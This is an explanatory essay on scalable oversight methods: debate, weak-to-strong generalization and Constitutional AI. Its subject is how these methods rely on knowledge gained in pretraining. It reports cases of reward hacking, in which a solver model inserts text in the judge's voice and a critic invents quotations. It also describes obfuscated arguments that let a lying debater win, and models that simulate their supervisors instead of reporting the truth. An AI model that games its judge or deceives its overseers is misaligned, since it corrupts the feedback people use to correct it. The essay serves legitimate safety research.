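# Why scalable oversight methods depend on knowledge supplied by pretraining

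## Pretraining, scalable oversight and the assumption the methods share

Scalable oversight is the attempt to supervise AI systems reliably on tasks that people cannot judge unaided. In some methods, a person judges a debate between two models. In others, a model grades answers against written principles, or a strong model learns from a weaker model's labels. Most of these methods start with a language model pretrained on a very large body of human writing, and they rely on what it learned from that writing. How much they rely on this knowledge, and for what, varies between methods and is partly an open question.

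### How developers train a language model

Pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, produces a base model by training it to predict a large body of mostly human-written text. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 independent experts, describes this stage as using billions or trillions of examples and tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips over weeks or months. Nobody labels which statements in the text are true or which requests are harmful. Still, a model that represents who married whom, or what a valid proof looks like, predicts text about marriages and proofs better, so training pushes it towards such representations.

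A base model continues text and does not readily follow instructions. Post-training is everything developers do to the model after pretraining. In supervised fine-tuning, they train it on further examples of the behaviour they want. In reinforcement learning, they reward some outputs and penalise others, and the reward may come from people's preferences (reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF) or from an automatic check, such as whether a program passes its tests. According to the same survey, capability gains since January 2025 have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation when the model is used, and less from larger models alone. It is therefore risky to attribute everything a finished model can do to pretraining.

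### Work that people cannot check

RLHF works as long as the people giving feedback can tell good output from bad. In his talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* (2023), Leike explains that this may stop because AI systems take on harder and harder tasks, while people's ability to evaluate them reliably does not keep up. His example is a model that writes an entire code base with subtle bugs, many of which a reviewer will miss. If a second model points to a line and gives an input that breaks it, the reviewer can confirm the bug much more easily than they could have found it. People don't need this kind of help with chess, because anyone can see who won. Leike's general principle is that evaluation is easier than generation, though he grants exceptions in cryptography.

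*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun et al., 2022) defines scalable oversight as the ability to supply reliable labels, reward signals or critiques in a way that stays effective after models reach broadly human-level performance. *Confirmation bias* (2025) defines it more broadly, as protocols that let a weaker system reliably supervise a stronger one, so the supervisor can also be a model. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov et al., 2023) uses the term only for methods that improve human supervision and treats its own work, in which a strong model has to do better than its supervisor's labels, as complementary, although the broader definition covers both.

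### The assumption

Burns and colleagues also state the shared assumption. They argue that a strong model trained on flawed labels can outperform the supervisor that wrote them because the supervisor doesn't need to teach it new capabilities, only to "elicit what the strong model already knows". Elicitation here means getting a model to use or report what it already represents.

The assumption has two parts. The first is that, before oversight begins, the model already represents the property the supervisor cares about (that an answer is true, that a request is harmful, that code does what the user asked) well enough to apply it to cases the supervisor cannot judge. The second is that the supervision carries enough information to single out that property. Either part can fail while the other holds. If a model has no usable concept of a security hole, showing it examples of secure code will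 not elicit one. A model that has an excellent concept of a security hole may still report whatever a hurried reviewer would have concluded.

Pretraining can supply different kinds of knowledge, and the differences matter here. It can supply facts, such as who wrote a certain book; concepts, such as "correct" or "harmful"; and skills, such as reasoning and using human language. Burns and colleagues suggest that a model able to write complicated code should intuitively also know whether the code follows the user's instructions. This inference from a skill to a concept is plausible, but a model could learn to produce code that usually fits a request without representing "fits the request" in a form that anyone can use separately.

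Bowman and colleagues borrow an example from Ajeya Cotra that shows how a model can have the relevant facts without the concepts or skills needed to use them. A language model has memorised more medical research than any one clinician, but also outdated and debunked research and a good deal of uninformed social media writing. To advise a patient well, it needs a concept that separates sound claims from debunked ones, and the skill to apply that concept to the patient's description of a rash. Non-clinicians trying to get reliable advice from the model must hope it already has the concept, because they cannot supply it.

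Their experiment also happens to separate facts from skills. People answered two sets of multiple-choice questions with the help of an unreliable chat assistant. One set came from MMLU, a collection of exam questions, many of them specialised. The researchers expected the assistant to contribute knowledge from pretraining and the people to help put it together. The other set came from QuALITY, a reading test on short stories of about 5,000 words, with a limit of five minutes per question. The stories contained the relevant facts, but people lacked the time to read them. On both sets, people with the assistant beat the assistant alone by about 10 percentage points and their own unaided scores by up to 36. The samples were small, with 100 questions and four participants per set, after the researchers dropped a fifth participant from each group who did better unaided than the model. Only the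 MMLU gain depends on specialised knowledge, since a model that could read English but knew no pharmacology would still be useful for the stories.

### Three tests of whether a model "knows" something

The simplest way to test whether a pretrained model has some piece of knowledge is to ask it. Burns and colleagues prompted base models from the GPT-4 family on seven language tasks, with either zero or five worked examples in the prompt. Most model sizes did poorly, but accuracy rose steeply for the largest, and on many tasks five examples in the prompt then worked about as well as fine-tuning. A right answer is good evidence that the model has the knowledge, at least where guessing is hard, but a wrong answer is much weaker evidence that the model lacks it, because outputs change with the phrasing of the question and with how the software samples words from the model's probabilities.

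A second test uses a model's internal activations, the numbers it computes on the way to an answer, instead of its output. Researchers train a simple classifier, called a linear probe, on these activations to see whether they can read a concept from them. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) compared this test with the first one on a common scale. For each question, they paired correct answers with incorrect ones and measured the share of pairs in which the correct answer got the higher score. The score came either from the model's output probabilities or from a probe. They tested three open-weight models on about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors.

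The probe ranked answers better than any score based on outputs, by a relative average of 40%, but the gap ranged from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the true answer above every wrong candidate even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts.

Training a probe requires questions with known answers, about 2,000 of them in this study, and a supervisor lacks those answers on the hardest tasks. A probe can also miss knowledge the model has. When Burns and colleagues used true labels throughout, probes averaged 72% accuracy over a set of language tasks and fine-tuning averaged 82%, so a linear readout of the final activations did not capture everything the model could use on those tasks.

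The remaining test is whether a few true labels are enough to bring the knowledge out. Bowman and colleagues call a model capable of a task if a small-to-moderate intervention, such as fine-tuning on a moderate amount of good data, makes it perform well; they take this as a sign that it "already has most of the skills and knowledge" required. The trouble is that "moderate" has no fixed size, and with enough data fine-tuning will teach a model things it never had. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, point out that a model with a latent capability and a model without it can begin with identical scores and both improve with training. They propose to measure how much the training itself added:

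EDL = Σ ℓ(θᵢ₋₁; xᵢ, yᵢ) − n · L_test(θ*)

The sum is the model's prediction loss on each of the n labels just before it trains on that label. The subtracted term is the loss that the finished model θ* would still have on n fresh examples. The difference is the information that training stored in the weights and that carries over to new cases. It is roughly zero for random labels. If a task has many separate parts that the model has yet to learn, the information gained per example grows until training has covered most of them. If the model already has the capability, a handful of examples may be enough to show it which task is meant. For instance, "4", "a simple addition problem" and "2 × 2" are all proper replies to "What is 2 + 2?", and one example shows which kind of reply the task calls for. Donoway and colleagues offer these cases as toy models, not as a full account of how neural networks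 learn.

None of the three tests shows where the knowledge came from. *LUMOS* (2026), a study that traces what models know back to their training data, objects that research of this kind rarely checks what the model saw in training. The objection applies to Gekhman and colleagues, whose three models had all been post-trained. The models probably did not learn about obscure record labels during post-training, but the experiment does not rule it out.

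### How many labels it takes to point to a concept

A standard result in learning theory gives a rough idea of how much existing knowledge helps. Suppose a learner chooses from a finite set H of candidate rules, or hypotheses, for labelling cases. One rule in the set is true, every label is correct, and the examples come at random from the same source as future cases. The learner picks any rule that fits all the labels it has seen.

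Call a rule bad if it would err on more than a fraction ε of new cases. A bad rule fits one random label with probability at most 1 − ε, and fits m of them with probability at most (1 − ε)^m, which is no more than e^(−εm). There are at most |H| bad rules, so the chance that any of them survives is at most |H|e^(−εm). To push this down to δ, the learner needs

m ≥ (1/ε)(ln|H| + ln(1/δ))

labels. UW-Madison's *Learning Theory Part 1*, a set of lecture slides, credits the bound to a 1987 paper by Blumer and colleagues.

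With ε = δ = 0.05, the learned rule must be right on at least 95% of new cases, with 95% confidence. Then 1/ε is 20 and ln(1/δ) is about 3.00. If pretraining has left the model with 16 concepts that might be what the labels are about, and truth is one of them, ln 16 is about 2.77 and the bound is 115.4, so 116 labels suffice. If the learner has no such shortlist and must search every rule that can be written in 10,000 bits (a little over a kilobyte), there are 2^10,000 candidates. The logarithm is then about 6,931 and the bound rises to 138,690 labels, roughly 1,200 times as many.

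Each doubling of the number of concepts adds about 14 labels. Of the 116 labels, about 60 are needed for the 95% confidence and about 55 for choosing among the concepts. A supervisor who could pick the examples might need far fewer labels. Four would be enough if each one ruled out half of the remaining concepts.

These figures are an illustration, not a forecast for any real model. According to UW-Madison's slides, most such analyses are worst-case and their bounds are generally not tight. A learner without the shortlist might therefore need far fewer than 138,690. A neural network also doesn't keep a tidy list of 16 concepts.

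The more serious problem is the condition that every label is correct. University of Illinois' *Lecture 24* (2025) states this condition explicitly, and scalable oversight exists because it fails. Suppose the supervisor is wrong on one case in ten, always on the same sort of case, perhaps because a confident tone is persuasive. Among 116 labels, about 12 will be wrong, and truth will not fit those 12. But a model that has learned from human writing may well have "what the supervisor would say" among its 16 concepts, and that concept fits all 116. Because the bound guarantees agreement with the labels, whether or not they are correct, it rules out truth with high probability, and collecting more labels raises that probability.

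Random errors would do less harm. If no concept on the list reproduced them, truth would still fit the labels best. The Illinois notes give a second bound for cases where no concept fits perfectly. Under that bound, with the same settings, about 1,293 labels are enough to measure how often each of the 16 concepts disagrees with the labels, to within five percentage points, and so to tell truth from any concept that differs from it substantially. But supervisors' mistakes tend to follow a pattern, and Burns and colleagues consider the patterned errors of their weak supervisors much harder to deal with than uniform noise. Which concept the model learns then depends partly on salience, meaning how readily it picks out one concept rather than another as the pattern behind the labels. Burns and colleagues expect future models to have salient representations of human behaviour. *Evaluation-Conditioned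 Training* (2026) recounts two terms from the literature on eliciting latent knowledge, which is what a model represents internally but does not necessarily state. A "direct translator" is a model that reports its own representation, and a "human simulator" is one that reports what a human judge would infer.

Two changes in training would test the assumption. Reinforcement learning from scratch, which starts from random weights and uses no human data, would remove the reason to expect "true" or "harmful" among the model's candidate concepts. Burns and colleagues suspect that capabilities are harder to elicit when a model learns them through reinforcement, without having observed humans perform them in the pretraining data. Training on synthetic data would still use text, but a model would have written or rewritten it, so the candidate concepts would depend on which ones that model passed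 on.

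## Debate: from self-play games to pretrained language models

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, originally proposed debate as a way to train two AI agents by having them argue in front of a human judge. They considered the dialogue systems of the time far from human performance, and cited the success of programs that had learned Go, chess and the video game Dota 2 by playing against themselves. Their proposal did not involve pretraining on human text. Researchers adopted that later, when they needed debaters that could argue in words.

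### The game and its theory

In debate, two agents see a question and each states an answer. They take turns making short statements until they reach a limit. A judge then reads the exchange and picks the agent that gave more true and useful information. The game is zero-sum, and training pushes each agent to win more often. The debate is there to train the agents, so afterwards a user can take an agent's opening answer without running a debate.

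Suppose the question is where to go on holiday. One agent, Alice, answers Alaska, and the other, Bob, answers Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so the judge leans towards Bob until Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time. Bob replies that the express passport service takes only two weeks. The debate ends when neither agent can say anything more that would change the judge's mind. The judge sees only the one line of argument the agents chose to contest, not a full list of considerations. If Alice's answer has a flaw, the debate exposes it only if Bob finds it and the judge understands it. The proposal therefore depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which Irving and colleagues call central and leave to experiment.

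They support it with an analogy from complexity theory, which classifies problems by the resources it takes to solve them. Replace the judge with a program H that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the length of the question q. Alice opens with a statement x₀, Bob replies with x₁, and so on. Alice can force a win exactly when

∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …) = 1

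That is, she has an opening statement such that, whatever Bob replies, she has a further reply, and so on until H finds in her favour. On its own, H can decide only the problems in P. With one statement to check, it can decide the problems in NP, whose solutions are easy to verify. If the number of turns can grow polynomially with the length of the question, it can decide every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. Computer scientists believe PSPACE is much larger.

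Nobody could check every number below 2^100 to count the primes, but Alice can state a total along with a count for each half of the range. If the total is wrong, at least one of the two counts is wrong too, and Bob says which. Alice then splits that half, and after about 100 rounds they disagree only about whether a single number is prime, which H can test.

The result holds for optimal play by debaters with unlimited computing power. Bob always knows which half contains the error because he can count the primes himself. In effect, the theorem assumes the debaters already have all the knowledge they could use, and shows that a much weaker judge can then access it. It does not cover how real agents would acquire that knowledge.

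### The digit experiment

Irving and colleagues ran one small test on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images. They trained the judge, an image network, on true labels but gave it only a few randomly chosen bright pixels from each image. It identified the right digit 59.4% of the time with six pixels and 48.2% with four. Then they let two debaters, who could see the whole image, choose the pixels. Each debater claimed a digit, and one always claimed the true digit. They took turns revealing one pixel at a time, and the judge chose whichever of the two digits it scored higher. The judge's accuracy rose to 88.9% with six pixels and 85.2% with four.

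Those figures depend on requiring the liar to name a false digit in advance. When the liar could change the lie during the game and won if the judge chose any wrong digit, accuracy was 74.4% and 59.7%, still better than with random pixels but by a much smaller margin.

None of the networks or programs had learned from any text. The debaters had not trained for the game either, but chose each pixel by a search that tried out 10,000 continuations against the judge. The honest debater did not have to recognise the digit, since the experimenters assigned it the true label. Its advantage over the judge was that it could see the image, and Irving and colleagues describe this as replacing "thinks better" with "knows more". The judge did need prior knowledge, which it got from labelled images, and the pixels it saw were always accurate. According to *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*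 (2019), Kovařík later trained an image classifier through debate, so in this narrow domain the game could also provide a training signal.

### Language models take over the debate

A debate in words needs debaters who can make an argument and a judge who can follow one. People and pretrained language models can do both. In the first experiments, researchers kept the idea of hidden information and used QuALITY, the reading test on which Bowman and colleagues had tried out their chat assistant. The debaters can read the whole story, but the judge sees only the excerpts they quote.

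*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) recounts that in early experiments, short debates on this test did not make judges more accurate. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, had more success with skilled human debaters, most of them from a university debating team. Bowman, in *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, puts their human judges' accuracy at 84%. Debate clearly beat consultancy, in which the judge questions a single adviser who argues for one answer. But Michael and colleagues caution that a hidden text is a limited stand-in for expertise, and that they have not shown debate extracts everything the debaters know.

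Language models then replaced the human debaters. Bowman describes an experiment at the AI company Anthropic that optimised debaters against a judge, all based on its model Claude 2. The judge's accuracy rose from 73% to 78% during training, even as the dishonest debater became more persuasive. Anthropic (2023) designed its framework to let a weaker judge learn whatever the stronger debater "could fully justify", which is less than everything the debater knows.

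In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) used stronger language models on the same kind of task. They made the models more persuasive by selecting among their arguments, without further training. According to Longterm Wiki's *AI Safety via Debate*, a second-hand summary, the human judges were 88% accurate, against a baseline of 60%. The debaters could again read a text that the judges could not, so much of the gain may come from the text rather than from what the debaters learned in pretraining.

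Closed-book questions are a better test of whether debate draws out pretrained knowledge, because the debaters can rely only on their training. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), by a team at Google DeepMind, varied the task, the protocol and the gap in ability between debaters and judge. Debate beat consultancy on every task, though this may owe much to how misleading a lone advocate can be. When the debaters had a text hidden from the judge, debate also beat having the judge answer directly without the text. But the closed-book results were discouraging. In his talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Michael notes that the team got no positive results for debate on tests such as MMLU and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, with a weaker language model as the judge.

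### Training models to win

The 2018 proposal was about training, but most of these experiments did not train the debaters. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, were the first to show that training language models to win debates can make the judge more accurate. They still used the reading test, with sides assigned in advance.

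Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, came much closer to the original idea. They took a pretrained model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, already fine-tuned on examples, and trained it further on competition mathematics. The judge was a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed fixed during training. In the baseline, which is reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), the model plays Alice, who solves a problem. Her reward is the share of eight judge votes that call her answer correct. In the debate condition, the same model also plays Bob, who writes a short critique of Alice's solution before the judge votes. Bob's reward is one minus Alice's. The researchers used the true answers only to measure the results.

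In the baseline, reward kept rising while accuracy fell. Alice learned to insert remarks in the voice of the judge or a critic, and by 60% of the way through training almost all her solutions contained them. With debate, the judge's verdicts stayed about as reliable as before for much longer. Accuracy peaked at 74.7%, closing about 45% of the gap between the baseline's peak (72.6%) and a model trained directly on the true answers (77.3%). More importantly, accuracy stayed near its peak with debate, whereas a developer without the true answers could not have known when to stop the baseline run.

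These gains depended on a 150-word limit on Bob's critiques. In trial runs without the limit, Bob won almost every debate by writing at length, and Kenton and colleagues think players will probably hack the judge unless developers restrict them. They also describe similar experiments by Wells and colleagues, in which the solver became more accurate while the critic learned to sway the judge with spurious objections.

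The trained model scored well above its judge, which solved 66.7% of the validation problems by itself, even though the model never saw a true answer in training. Scalable oversight aims for this result, but debate may not have taught the model any new mathematics. Although the model started slightly below the judge, Kenton and colleagues think it had more latent capability. They did not vary its pretraining, so their results can't show how much of the improvement came from ability the model already had.

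### What the debaters need and what the judge needs

A debater has to know the right answer, or at least recognise a wrong one, and find an argument that the judge will accept. Kenton and colleagues tested these two abilities separately by training Bob with true labels on fixed solutions by Alice. Bob learned to classify the solutions accurately as right or wrong, but improved only slowly when he had to persuade the judge of the correct verdict. They suspect that the judge's votes were too noisy or that the judge was too hard to persuade. In either case, Bob had the necessary knowledge but struggled to persuade the judge with it.

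The judge needs less knowledge of the subject, though it is hard to say how much less. Irving and colleagues imagine a dispute over a proof in category theory, a very abstract branch of mathematics. Both debaters accept that the free functor is the left adjoint of a forgetful functor, that forgetful functors are unique and that left adjoints are unique. They disagree on whether the free functor is unique. A judge who has no idea what a functor is can still see that the free functor must be unique, because this requires only the skill of following an inference, not knowledge of category theory. But much human reasoning uses concepts that nobody can manipulate so mechanically, and Irving and colleagues doubt that a judge who lacks such a concept could judge an argument about it.

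In experiments with AI judges, the judge's ability has mattered a great deal. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested debate on code, logic and mathematics and found that it improved on consultancy only when the judge was above a certain level of capability. Kenton and colleagues report that the same team's *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) found that debate without training helps only when the critic is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

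A longer debate can partly make up for a weak judge. Kenton and colleagues removed their judge's private reasoning and limited its replies to fewer than 50 words, so that it could hardly solve the problems itself. Training then went wrong faster, but letting Alice reply to Bob's critique brought her accuracy back nearly to its level with the normal judge.

The judge's existing beliefs are another obstacle. Irving and colleagues worried in 2018 that people would judge arguments by whether they already agreed with the conclusion. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* found that human judges revised their mistakes but weaker models did not. This is encouraging for debate with human judges, but developers who train at scale mostly have to use models as judges.

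Young (2026), in *Knowledge Divergence and the Value of Debate for Scalable Oversight*, turns from the judge to the debaters and argues that debate is valuable only in so far as they know different things. He represents what each model knows as a set of directions in a shared space, and the quality of an answer as its extent along one preferred direction. Let K be the best score that the better of the two models can reach alone, and η the relevant knowledge that only the other model has. Debate then adds

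Δ = √(K² + η²) − K

The gain is about 0.008, on a scale whose maximum is 1, when K = 0.6 and η = 0.1. Raising η to 0.6 increases the gain to about 0.25. If both models learned from the same corpus and so represent the same things, η is zero and debate does no better than RLAIF with a single model.

In the experiment by Kenton and colleagues, debate did better than RLAIF even though Alice and Bob shared all their weights. Taken at face value, Young's result implies that debate between two copies of one pretrained model is pointless. The two findings differ probably because Young assumes that the score is always right and that each debater always finds its best answer. He does not model a judge that the debaters can fool, which is the problem Bob's critiques helped with. His result is more plausible as a limit on facts, since two copies of a model whose training didn't cover some piece of chemistry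 will not discover it by arguing.

### Obfuscated arguments

Debate can fail even when both debaters know the right answer. In the prime-counting game, Bob could always point to the half of the range that contained the error. A real debater may know that an argument is wrong but be unable to say where the error is. Beth Barnes described this as the obfuscated arguments problem in 2020, after it had come up in experiments. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) explains it with a different question about primes.

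Suppose Alice claims that x, the product of two very large primes, is prime. Bob can run a fast test that shows, with near certainty, that it is not. Alice then divides the smaller numbers into intervals and asserts of each one that it contains no factor of x. At least one of these assertions is false, but Bob would have to factor x to know which, and much of modern cryptography relies on nobody being able to do that quickly. Whichever interval he picks, Alice divides it again and repeats the claim. She most likely wins, although both of them know that she is wrong.

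More pretraining would not obviously help Bob, because he already has the relevant fact. He lacks a feasible way to compute an objection from it that the judge can check. In terms of the assumption behind scalable oversight, the model represents the truth, but the procedure fails to elicit it.

One remedy is to let the judge decline to pick a winner, as Anthropic proposed in 2023. An earlier theoretical protocol by Brown-Cohen and colleagues required debaters to write out the whole argument in a form people can check. This is safe but gives up the short debates that made debate attractive.

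### Prover-estimator debate

In the newer protocol, Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, only has to say how likely each one is to be true, rather than find the flaw. Alice then picks a subclaim for which she thinks Bob's probability is too high or too low, and the debate moves to it. She earns a reward only if she is right about the direction of his error. Human judgment decides the last round.

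Suppose Alice obfuscates with ten subclaims, one of which is false, and neither player can tell which. Bob gives each a 10% chance of being false. The one Alice picks is probably true, so Bob's estimate is off by about 10 percentage points. If she does the same thing within that subclaim, his estimate is off by only about one point. Alice gains almost nothing, and Bob only needs a calibrated estimate of how much might be wrong, which is a weaker requirement than finding the flaw.

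For an honest Alice to win, two conditions must hold. The first, provability, requires that on nearly all questions, a single strategy available to her answers the original question and every subclaim correctly. Brown-Cohen and colleagues comment that such a model "in some sense 'knows' the correct answer". Their theorem states as an explicit premise what other methods assume about pretrained models, but it doesn't require the knowledge to come from pretraining.

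The second condition, stability, is that small errors in the subclaims must not add up to a large error in the conclusion. If each subclaim is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion may change with probability at most ρε, for some modest number ρ. For example, if a conclusion rests on four true subclaims but requires only three of them, two must fail to overturn it, so ρ is 2. If it requires all four, as a step-by-step proof does, one failure overturns it, so ρ is 4.

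In training, a Bob who challenged subclaims at random under the old protocol would need on the order of 4^5 = 1,024 debates to catch a single flaw, if there were five rounds with four subclaims each. The new protocol needs on the order of ρ^5 debates, which is 32 when ρ is 2 but the same 1,024 when ρ is 4. It therefore suits conclusions that rest on many pieces of evidence much better than it suits long proofs.

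If either condition fails, an honest Alice may lose, but a dishonest Alice still can't win on average against a suitable Bob. A gap in the model's knowledge then leads to fewer useful answers but not to false ones. Developers could also notice the gap, because Alice's average payoff would stay below a known threshold.

The number of subclaims per round has to stay small for the guarantee to be useful, because Bob may need more computation than Alice by a factor that grows exponentially with that number. The July 2026 revision corrects an error in the definition of stability in an earlier version of the main theorem. The proof shows only that a suitable Bob exists. It constructs him by a procedure that compares his estimates with the truth at every step, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues say nobody could run it. Whether ordinary training would find such an estimator is an open question.

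### Whether self-play could supply the knowledge

Irving and colleagues give a reason to think that debaters could learn without pretraining. If both start by playing randomly, each only has to beat a random opponent at first, then a slightly better one, and the task gets harder as the other player improves. They regard AlphaZero, which learned Go this way, as a case of debate in which the rules of the game serve as the judge.

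The self-play argument is much weaker for language. Two programs that play Go at random still finish their games, and the rules always determine the right winner. If two debaters choose words at random, they produce gibberish, and a judge's preference between two pieces of gibberish has nothing to do with truth. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words, there are about 10^94 possible 20-word statements. Even if a trillion trillion of them were good arguments, the chance of producing one at random would be about 1 in 10^70. The win-or-lose verdict on a debate carries at most one bit of information, so learning English from verdicts would be very slow. Irving and colleagues mention the option of training debaters on statements written by people.

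A pretrained model starts from a far better position, but exploration can still fail, because reinforcement learning cannot reinforce an argument that the model never produces. If the model produces the winning honest argument with probability p, the chance that it appears at least once in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^n. With eight attempts, that is about 0.8% for p = 1/1,000 and about 0.008% for p = 1/100,000. On 9% of questions, the answer that Gekhman and colleagues' probe ranked first never appeared in 1,000 samples, which suggests that this is a practical problem.

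Training can still reach a better argument if cruder versions of it already win a little more often, since each win makes the better version more likely. For this to work, the judge has to reward arguments for getting closer to the truth, not just for sounding right. Kenton and colleagues found that Bob learned to point out steps Alice had really skipped, but with the weakened judge he also learned to make up quotations from her solution.

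Self-play also did not improve the players indefinitely. Irving and colleagues had feared that it might cycle, with honest agents forgetting how to expose lies until one of them started lying again. Kenton and colleagues saw no clear sign of this, but they found that both players seemed to stop improving by about 40% of the way through training, while accuracy was still below what the true answers made possible.

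Even in principle, self-play can add only some kinds of knowledge. With enough computation, a debater can work out the number of primes below 2^100, because the answer follows from definitions that both sides share. But as Irving and colleagues point out, debaters can't usefully debate the outcome of a coin toss if nobody ever reveals the coin. Similarly, to debate who wrote a certain book or whether a drug works, they must have read the answer somewhere, or be able to look it up or run the trial.

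## Constitutional AI: a pretrained model as the judge

Constitutional AI uses a language model as the judge, a role that a person can fill in debate. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues developed the method at Anthropic to train a harmless assistant without any human labels of harmful answers (*Constitutional AI*, 2022). People write a short list of principles, the "constitution", and a few worked examples, and a model applies them to a very large number of answers.

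Constitutional AI uses RLAIF, a broader method in which a model supplies the feedback that people supply in RLHF. RLAIF does not require a constitution. In Kenton and colleagues' experiments, for example, the judge only had to assess whether a solution was correct. Constitutional AI adds written principles and a stage of supervised fine-tuning.

Bai and colleagues point out that the principles contain few bits of information. A sentence or two cannot explain what harm is, so a principle works only if the model reading it already has a usable concept of harm.

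### Critique and revision

The first stage starts with a model trained with RLHF only for helpfulness. The researchers give it prompts meant to provoke harmful answers. In one example, the prompt is a request for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi, and the model recommends an app. The researchers then instruct it to identify ways in which its answer is harmful, unethical or illegal, and it writes that hacking into someone's wifi invades their privacy and may be against the law. They next instruct it to rewrite the answer without the harmful content, and the new answer advises the user against hacking the wifi.

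The principle gives the model a task (find the harm and remove it) and some broad categories of harm, such as racism and crime, but it doesn't mention wifi or privacy. So the model must already know that a home network belongs to somebody and that breaking into it is an intrusion. It must also be able to rewrite text on request, an ability that comes partly from RLHF. The worked examples mainly show the format. Without them, the model sometimes wrote a critique where it should have written a revision.

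Bai and colleagues ran four rounds of critique and revision on each of 182,831 prompts, drawing one of 16 principles at random for each round. Using more principles did not significantly change how harmless the revisions were. A model with 52 billion parameters often made inaccurate or overstated criticisms, yet its revisions were generally less harmful than its first answers. Large models did almost as well when they revised without writing a critique first, so they apparently did not need to spell out the harm to remove it. Small models did benefit from writing the critique.

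Next, the researchers fine-tune a fresh pretrained model on the revised answers, mixed with helpful answers to ordinary requests. The model learns which kind of answer to give from these examples, without being shown the principles, so that it produces acceptable answers often enough for reinforcement learning to work.

### One comparison, from principle to reward

In the second stage, the fine-tuned model writes two answers to each provoking prompt. A separate feedback model receives the conversation, the two answers labelled (A) and (B), and a principle from a second list of 16. One of these principles ends with "Choose the less harmful response." The text given to the feedback model ends with "The answer is:", and the researchers record the probability it assigns to each option as the continuation.

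Suppose answer A explains how to guess the neighbour's password, and answer B declines and suggests asking the neighbour for access. The feedback model might give "(A)" a probability of 0.06 and "(B)" 0.54, with the rest spread over other continuations. Rescaling these two numbers to add up to one gives 0.1 and 0.9, which become the label. The principle supplies only a question and the word "harmful", so the model has to supply the knowledge that guessing a password leads to an intrusion, and that an intrusion is worse than leaving a user without wifi.

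In the basic version, the feedback model is a base model that has not been trained on labels of harm. Its choice depends on which answer pretraining has made more likely to follow the question, given a few worked examples. Oversight draws on pretraining more directly here than anywhere in debate. A variant uses a model trained by RLHF to be helpful, which reasons step by step before it chooses. The model usually favors one option strongly after reasoning, with probabilities close to 0 or 1, so Bai and colleagues limited them to between 40% and 60%.

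The labels then train a preference model, a language model that gives each answer a score r. In the standard formula, the probability that B is the better answer depends on the difference between the scores:

P(B better than A) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_B − r_A))

A label of 0.9 therefore trains the preference model toward a score difference of ln 9, or about 2.2. Capping labels at 60% limits that difference to ln 1.5, or about 0.41. The model is given the answers and labels but not the principles, so it has to infer the standard behind the labels, which its pretraining makes easier. Bai and colleagues trained it on 182,831 AI comparisons for harmlessness and 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness.

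Finally, reinforcement learning trains the assistant to write answers with high scores. Developers usually add a penalty, with strength β, for moving away from the starting model π₀. The best possible trade-off gives each answer y the probability

π(y) ∝ π₀(y) · e^(r(y)/β)

With β = 1, a difference of 2.2 multiplies the odds of B over A by nine. If the starting model wrote A nine times as often as B, the two are now equally likely.

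Crowdworkers judged the resulting assistant less harmful than one trained on human labels of harm, and it almost never gave evasive answers. The comparison somewhat favored the new assistant, because Bai and colleagues had collected the human labels under instructions that probably rewarded evasiveness, then told the crowdworkers in the final test to prefer answers that explained a refusal.

### How well base models recognise harm

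Before relying on the judge, Bai and colleagues tested whether language models could pick the more helpful, honest and harmless of two answers. They wrote 217 harder pairs, mostly about subtle harms, because models already scored well over 90% on the existing 221. In some of the new pairs, the correct choice was a harmless and helpful answer over an evasive one.

Accuracy on the full set of 438 pairs rose with model size, and step-by-step reasoning improved it considerably for the larger models. The trend suggested that models with more than 52 billion parameters would match the preference models used for comparison, which were trained on several hundred thousand human labels.

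This is good evidence that pretraining supplies much of the judge's competence, because the base models had never trained on labels of harm. But larger models are also better at answering multiple-choice questions, so a small model may have failed because of the format, not because it lacked the concept of harm. The researchers did not vary the pretraining text, so the result cannot show which part of it mattered. They also wrote the answer key, so a model scores well by agreeing with them about harm.

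### One general principle against many specific ones

If a model already has a rich concept of harm, a vague principle should work nearly as well as a detailed list. Kundu, Bai and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI*, using the idea "do what's best for humanity". They compared two constitutions meant to discourage a model from seeking risk and from expressing a desire for power, self-preservation, self-replication or an identity of its own. The specific constitution had four principles for each of these traits. The general one had nine wordings of the single idea, such as asking which answer was less risky for humanity in the long run.

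A base model with 175 billion parameters compared pairs of answers under each constitution, and its choices provided the training data for two preference models. The questions and answers were the same, so only the principles differed. On nine sets of test questions about the traits, the general principle did slightly worse than the specific ones. It was weakest on the desire for an identity, where its preference model chose the harmless answer only about 60% of the time. Kundu and colleagues suggest that this trait is less obviously connected to the good of humanity.

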